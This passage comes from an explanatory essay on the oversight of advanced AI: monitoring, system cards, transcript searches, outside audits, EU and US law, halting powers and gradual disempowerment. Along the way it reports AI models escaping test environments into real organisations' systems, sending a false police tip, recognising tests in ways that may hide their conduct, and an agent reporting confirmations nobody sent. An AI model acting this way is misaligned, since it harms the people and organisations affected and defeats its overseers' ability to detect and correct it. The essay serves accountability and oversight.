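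A signal like this could help when the written reasoning reveals nothing. An agency might send a case to a human whenever the signal was high. But the label is the researchers' interpretation, and it doesn't show that the model feels desperate. A strong signal makes misconduct more likely but not certain, so somebody still has to check what the model did. Researchers have found patterns for some kinds of behaviour, but a supervisor can't tell from those how many remain undiscovered. Training a model to weaken the pattern might hide the problem instead of solving it, as Google's penalty did with words.

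### Tests that the model recognises

Developers publish test results when they release a model, usually in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip, covers topics including how the model behaves when it works autonomously and whether it cheats on tests. These results are available before the public starts using the model, so they come earlier than an incident report. But it is hard to know whether the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

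Willison (2025) quotes the card's explanation for leaving out some results. One set of tests used far-fetched scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised tests without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation of that kind. The model's reasoning was valuable here, because a model that behaved the same way but never mentioned the test might have got a reassuring score.

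The false tip came nine months later from a routine exercise that looked nothing like those scenarios. Developers can make their tests more realistic, but they can't test a model on every web page it might visit.

Outside testers can also find problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (about 21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The tests therefore caused some of the harm that testing is supposed to prevent. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so this is not the rate to expect in ordinary use.

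### Using AI to read the records

People can't read everything that these systems write. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent's help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January.

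Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, reviewing the flagged transcripts by hand would take about 90 people a full year. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Without AI, nobody could have done this search at all. But it leaves several things unchecked:

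- Claude saw only the 2% of transcripts that the first scan flagged. If that scan missed one, no reviewer looked at it.
- Finding four known incidents is a weak test. A search that missed a quarter of all incidents would still find all four about 32% of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32), and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.
- Claude was reviewing the work of Claude models, and closely related models may overlook the same things. People could check this by reading a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared.
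- A search finds mainly what its designers tell it to look for. Anthropic discovered the false police tip 19 days after it published these results. It considers the tip much less serious than the break-ins, so the results were not wrong, but the police would still have wanted to know.

AI can also monitor a system while it works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious. It is meant to detect models trying to leave a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This solves the timing problem for the actions it recognises. It probably wouldn't have stopped the false tip, because the model was supposed to be using websites. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all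 its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### What outsiders can see

Most of this evidence belongs to the developer, and other people see only parts of it.

| Evidence | Developer | Regulators and outside testers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and logs | Everything it has kept | Logs from their own tests, and what the developer shares | Incidents that someone publishes |
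| Written reasoning | Full text | Depends on the access they have | Often only a summary |
| Internal computations | Full access | Rarely, unless the developer agrees | Only for models that anyone can download |
| Test results | All of them | Their own, and what the developer shares | Published reports |

Some companies, such as DeepSeek in China, let anyone download many of their models. Researchers can study these models' reasoning and internal computations without asking permission. They still can't see what the developer's own copies did in tests, or what copies run by other companies are doing for customers.

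Regulators can sometimes demand more. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents from developers of general-purpose models and, in some circumstances, evaluate the models. But a regulator has to know what to ask for. In August, it could hardly have requested the transcript of the false police tip, because even Anthropic didn't know the tip existed.

The public depends mostly on what developers choose to report. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and limited the detail about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies and notified each agency. These are good reasons to withhold details, but without those details readers can't check Anthropic's judgement that the cases had minimal impact. The Philadelphia case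 is an exception because the police made their own statement, which criticised the delay.

Google's safety report includes sections on independent testing for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Such tests give readers a second opinion, though testers who see a model only before its release can't know what it will do afterwards.

Giving outsiders access can also help the developer notice things it overlooked. While preparing files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed the transcripts that its first search had missed. It might have found the fourth break-in eventually, but it had already finished its search and published the results.

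## Which powers turn visibility into oversight of advanced AI systems?

Suppose a regulator obtains the logs of the credit agency's AI agent. They show that the agent closed hundreds of disputes by reporting confirmations that no lender had sent. The regulator now knows more than the agency's managers do, but the agent is still running and the files are still wrong. To change that, people need powers that a log can't give them:

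| Power | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Independent access and testing | The developer chooses what outsiders see |
| Standing to complain | People who notice a fault can't make anyone look at it |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees who know of a danger keep quiet |
| Binding standards | Nobody can show that a bad result breaks a rule |
| Authority to halt | The harm continues while people argue about it |
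| Reversal or repair | Victims are left with the damage |
| Sanctions | Ignoring the regulator is cheaper than obeying |
| Capacity to manage without the system | A halt would do so much damage that nobody orders one |

Lawmakers have begun to grant some of these powers over developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on January 1, 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

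### Testing a model without the developer's permission

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish auditors hired by a company from third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists. They argue that any auditor needs at least "black-box" access, meaning the auditor can choose a model's inputs and see its outputs, but not its inner workings. This access lets the company keep its algorithms secret and lets the auditor repeat the same test after the company retrains the model. An auditor with only black-box access can't tell what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and so may also need documents or deeper access.

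Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test, which helps show how much access an auditor needs. Suppose a developer claims that its agent breaks out of a test environment in fewer than 1% of runs, and allows an auditor 50 runs. An agent that broke out in exactly 1% of runs would still have about a 60% chance of completing all 50 without breaking out (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.60). With 300 runs, that chance falls to about 5%.

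The starting assumption in a test of an agent's safety can be compared to a legal presumption. If the law presumes that the agent is safe until an auditor proves otherwise, the developer benefits from allowing very few test runs. If the developer has to prove that the agent is safe, it benefits from allowing many.

The EU has granted regulators the broadest access to AI models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for the source code. It may do this when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by issuing an alert.

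California and New York rely more on what developers report about themselves. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much third-party evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply by saying that it used none.

An inspector also needs colleagues who can understand what the company hands over. According to an Agence Europe headline, 40 of the 140 staff members of the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls the office significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office's work has also grown because, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, the AI Omnibus made it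 the only supervisor of many systems that companies build on models from their own corporate group.

### Who can raise the alarm?

A consumer group that hears from fifty people whose disputes the agent closed might see the pattern, but it needs someone with inspection powers to take up its complaint and investigate further. The EU now has confidential tools for individuals, organisations and whistleblowers to report problems, according to the Hellenic Copyright Organization. The AI Office still decides whether to investigate.

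Private parties cannot sue under the RAISE Act, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains. A company hacked by an AI agent may be able to sue for its losses under older laws, but it would usually learn only what a court orders disclosed about the model.

Employees often know of a danger long before anyone outside does. SB 53 bans developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report serious risks to the authorities. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that this protection covers only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds evidence of a break-in while maintaining the servers might not qualify. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that legislators also removed protection for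 contractors, who may be easier to dismiss than employees.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), she can win only an injunction and her legal fees. An injunction might stop the company from punishing her further, but someone deciding whether to risk a well-paid career would probably also want to be able to claim damages.

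Developers must report some incidents themselves. New York gives them 72 hours, while California gives them 15 days (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York's deadline starts when the developer identifies the incident, so it wouldn't speed up the discovery of something like the false police tip. A developer that searches its records less often will have less to report, unless the law also requires it to search.

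### Standards that developers write for themselves

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, share assessments of catastrophic risk with the state and report critical incidents, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. But the law doesn't set a maximum level of risk. Each developer describes in its framework how it will manage catastrophic risk, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework. A vague framework therefore gives the state little to enforce, just as vague privacy policies do in the US.

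The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, regardless of what they have promised. Many follow a code of practice that explains how to do this. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among those that had signed by May 2026, and Meta as the most prominent company that hadn't. This duty gives a regulator a rule to enforce even when a company's own framework is weak, but the regulator and the company may disagree about how much reduction is enough.

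For now, a general duty backed by inspections is probably better than a precise limit that nobody can measure properly. A precise limit would be easier to enforce. Lawmakers could, for example, ban the release of any agent that breaks out of a standard test environment more than once in 10,000 runs. But developers might then train their models to pass that test, and the models may recognise it anyway.

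### Stopping a model and repairing the damage

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has uncovered, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can't switch off the model itself, so it relies on the developer to obey and can fine the developer for refusing. A recall applies to the market, so it may not stop a company from using the model in its own research.

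In 2024, the California Legislature passed a more direct measure, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). It would have required developers, before training a model, to build in the ability to shut it down completely. The governor vetoed the bill. SB 53, which replaced it a year later, relies on disclosure and penalties.

Congress might grant a stronger power while weakening the existing ones. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, but that their draft would also override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would suspend state laws for three years. Neither draft is law. If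 Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without passing the power to block models, regulators would have less information and still no authority to halt a model.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct would require its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). In September, Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and it planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. The shutdown rule could be valuable if the training works, since an order to halt a model is no use if the model resists. But the code wouldn't give outsiders power over Microsoft, which would still decide when to shut a model down and could rewrite the code.

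Stopping an AI system also does not undo the harm it has already done. After the credit agency switches off its agent, hundreds of people still have debts on their files that no lender confirmed. The agency can use the log to find and reopen those disputes, but the regulator needs the authority to order this, because otherwise it would happen only if the agency chose to pay for it.

The new laws offer victims little redress. A fine under the AI Act doesn't compensate the people a model has harmed. A developer under investigation can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, but these concern reducing systemic risk. Errors in a few hundred credit files probably wouldn't count as a systemic risk, so the people affected would have to rely on existing privacy and credit laws to correct their records.

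### How much does disobedience cost?

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, withholding information, refusing access for an evaluation and ignoring a request to restrict a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but the article contains only one maximum. The difference matters because a company with something to hide would rather pay a small fine than let an inspector in.

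In California, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Legislators reduced it from $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and 3% of its revenue would be $600 million. New York's penalties, in the version the governor first signed, rise to $3 million for later violations. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, and a company may fear bad publicity more than the fine. But a penalty of that size gives a large developer little reason to delay a profitable release.

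A maximum fine also does not deter anyone who expects never to pay it. The Commission's experience with social media companies suggests that an investigation can have some effect before any fine. Christoph observes that none of the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act led to a fine in the first year, but the platforms took their duties more seriously once it began asking questions.

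| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by outsiders | AI Office or its experts, with source code if needed | Developers report their own assessments | Developers report their own assessments |
| Standard | Assess and reduce systemic risk | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
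| Halt | Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | No recall power | No recall power |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The EU's powers will reach some models later than the table indicates, because developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply with the Act.

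### The first test of the EU's powers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by its models at three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Before its new powers began in August, the office would have had to accept what the companies chose to send.

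The requests cover external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on October 9 to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of December 6, the Commission had therefore neither opened a formal investigation nor fined OpenAI or Anthropic.

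It may turn out that the Act doesn't cover what happened. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October, and some lawyers think that an exemption for research puts the tests out of reach. The Act contains two such exemptions, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces:

1. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.
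2. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Testing in real-world conditions does not qualify.

The first exemption probably won't help OpenAI or Anthropic much, because they develop models in order to sell them. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that this exemption is narrow, and that the Act generally applies once a company starts using a model, even if only its own staff use it. But Apollo Research accepts that the second exemption covers testing before a model is in use. If the models that escaped were not yet in use, even this broad reading of the Act seems to favour the companies.

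The Commission could ask whether the agents' escapes show poor risk assessment for models that the companies had already released. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as such a failure. This would be a better argument than replying that the tests took place in real-world conditions because the agents reached real organisations. That reply is difficult to defend, since the companies had meant to keep the agents in closed environments.

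If the exemption does apply, the Act has a serious gap, because an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same harm whether or not its developer has started selling it. California's law at least requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. However, the state can't order a developer to stop that use.

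### Why dependence weakens the power to halt

Suppose the credit agency's regulator has every power in the law, and its experts find a 2% chance that the agent will corrupt records on a huge scale and cause a loss of €500 million. The expected loss is €10 million (0.02 × €500 million). Halting the agent would prevent that loss but cost €30 million, because the agency has dismissed the people who used to investigate disputes and thousands of lenders rely on its files. A regulator who compares the two figures would leave the agent running.

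Now suppose the agency had kept a trained team that could take over within a day, so a halt would cost only €5 million. The regulator would then order the halt on the same evidence and the same estimate of the risk.

A halt is worth ordering when

p × L > C

where p is the chance of the loss, L is its size and C is the cost of halting. The regulator acts once p exceeds C ÷ L. Without the team, that threshold is 6% (30 ÷ 500), and with the team it is 1% (5 ÷ 500). The team makes no difference if the chance of disaster is 10%, when the regulator should halt the agent anyway, or 0.2%, when it shouldn't. It matters for the warnings in between, and early evidence of a fault will often fall there.

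On these figures, the team saves €5 million each time such a warning comes, because the regulator pays €5 million for a halt instead of accepting an expected loss of €10 million. If a warning came every two years, the team would be worth up to €2.5 million a year. The agency may still refuse to pay for the team, since much of the loss would fall on borrowers. It might even prefer to be hard to shut down. The law would then have to require a fallback before the agency depends on the agent. The EU and state rules for developers of general-purpose models don't require this of the developers' customers.

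A documented fallback may not work in practice. Investigators who haven't handled a dispute for three years will have forgotten how, and the lenders may have closed the phone lines they used. The agency could test the fallback by switching the agent off for a day every few months. In Idaho, the court could suspend the care cuts because the state had a usable fallback, which was to keep paying the earlier budgets.

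### Can people lose influence without any hidden act?

Dependence can also spread through a whole society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system ever seized power or deceived anyone. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
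2. AI systems become cheaper or better at this work, and competition pushes companies and governments to use them.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to listen to them. A strike, for example, loses its force if software can do the strikers' jobs.
4. The changes reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that favour it, and AI-written media can make people more willing to accept those laws.

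The researchers compare this to states that live on oil revenue. A government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes can ignore more of their demands.

All of this could happen in full view. Companies could publish how many jobs they had automated, and governments could announce every office they had handed to software. People would be well informed about their declining influence but less and less able to act on what they knew.

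Critics answer that AI systems that faithfully served their users would warn them of this and help them resist it. The critics add that people would still own the companies and have the vote, and that politicians take great care not to upset pensioners, even though pensioners no longer work.

Even faithful systems would not solve the whole problem. If each company's AI faithfully helped it beat its rivals by replacing staff, the combined result might be one that no owner or worker wanted. The pensioner example also depends on a government that still needs voters and obeys election results. But people could pass laws against the worst outcomes while they still have plenty of influence, and *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't show that they would fail to. The paper relies on reasoning and historical comparison, so it makes the danger plausible without showing how likely it is. It still gives governments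 a reason to keep human staff in a few essential roles, such as in the courts and the police, even where software would be cheaper.

### Could stronger overseers make things worse?

A government that can recall a model can also use that power against a company whose owners criticise it, or to demand changes to what the model tells people about an election. The opposite danger is capture, where regulators become too friendly with the companies they supervise. This is a real risk in AI because few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them work for developers or hope to.

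The EU has some protection against both. Before it fines a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the company a chance to respond, and the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The scientific panel consists mostly of academics who serve in a personal capacity, and no country can have more than three of them. These rules make it harder to punish a company unfairly, but they do less about a regulator that is too lenient, because nobody appeals when it fails to open an investigation. An outside auditor could check for leniency, as the State Comptroller did in New York.

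Access also creates security risks. If a regulator keeps its own copy of a powerful model, thieves have a second place to steal it from. Inspectors can avoid most of this danger by testing the model on the developer's computers, and black-box access is often enough. When they need the source code or the model's internal computations, they can examine these on the developer's premises.

The same arrangements protect trade secrets from competitors. Companies also worry that regulators will publish what they learn, and California has largely accepted this concern. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal risk assessments and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the public will get a yearly report with anonymised and combined information about incidents, according to ZwillGen. This secrecy is reasonable for details that would help an attacker, but it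 prevents residents from judging whether the state responded well to a particular incident. A court or legislative committee should therefore be able to see the full reports.

Developers also object that oversight takes time. A six-month evaluation might delay a model that could help doctors or find software flaws before criminals do. Regulators can also be slow to act against a harmful system. The European Commission says on its AI Act help desk that its "first tool of choice" is a technical discussion with the developer, and that it may use its formal powers if that isn't enough. That approach is reasonable when a document is missing, but a company could keep talking for months while an agent continues to break into computers.

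One answer to both problems is a short emergency halt. A regulator could stop an agent for, say, 14 days on limited evidence, and would then have to persuade a judge to extend the order. The developer would lose two weeks at most to a false alarm, and the public would not have to wait for a full investigation before the agent was stopped.

How much evidence the regulator needs should also depend on whether anyone could repair the harm. If the credit agency's agent wrongly closes a dispute, the agency can reopen it, so the agency can reasonably let the agent work and review the results itself every evening. If an agent publishes a hospital's patient records, nobody can undo the disclosure, and a fine two years later won't help the patients. A person should have to approve actions like that in advance. Approval will slow the agent down, and it is worthwhile only if the person has enough time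 and information to refuse.
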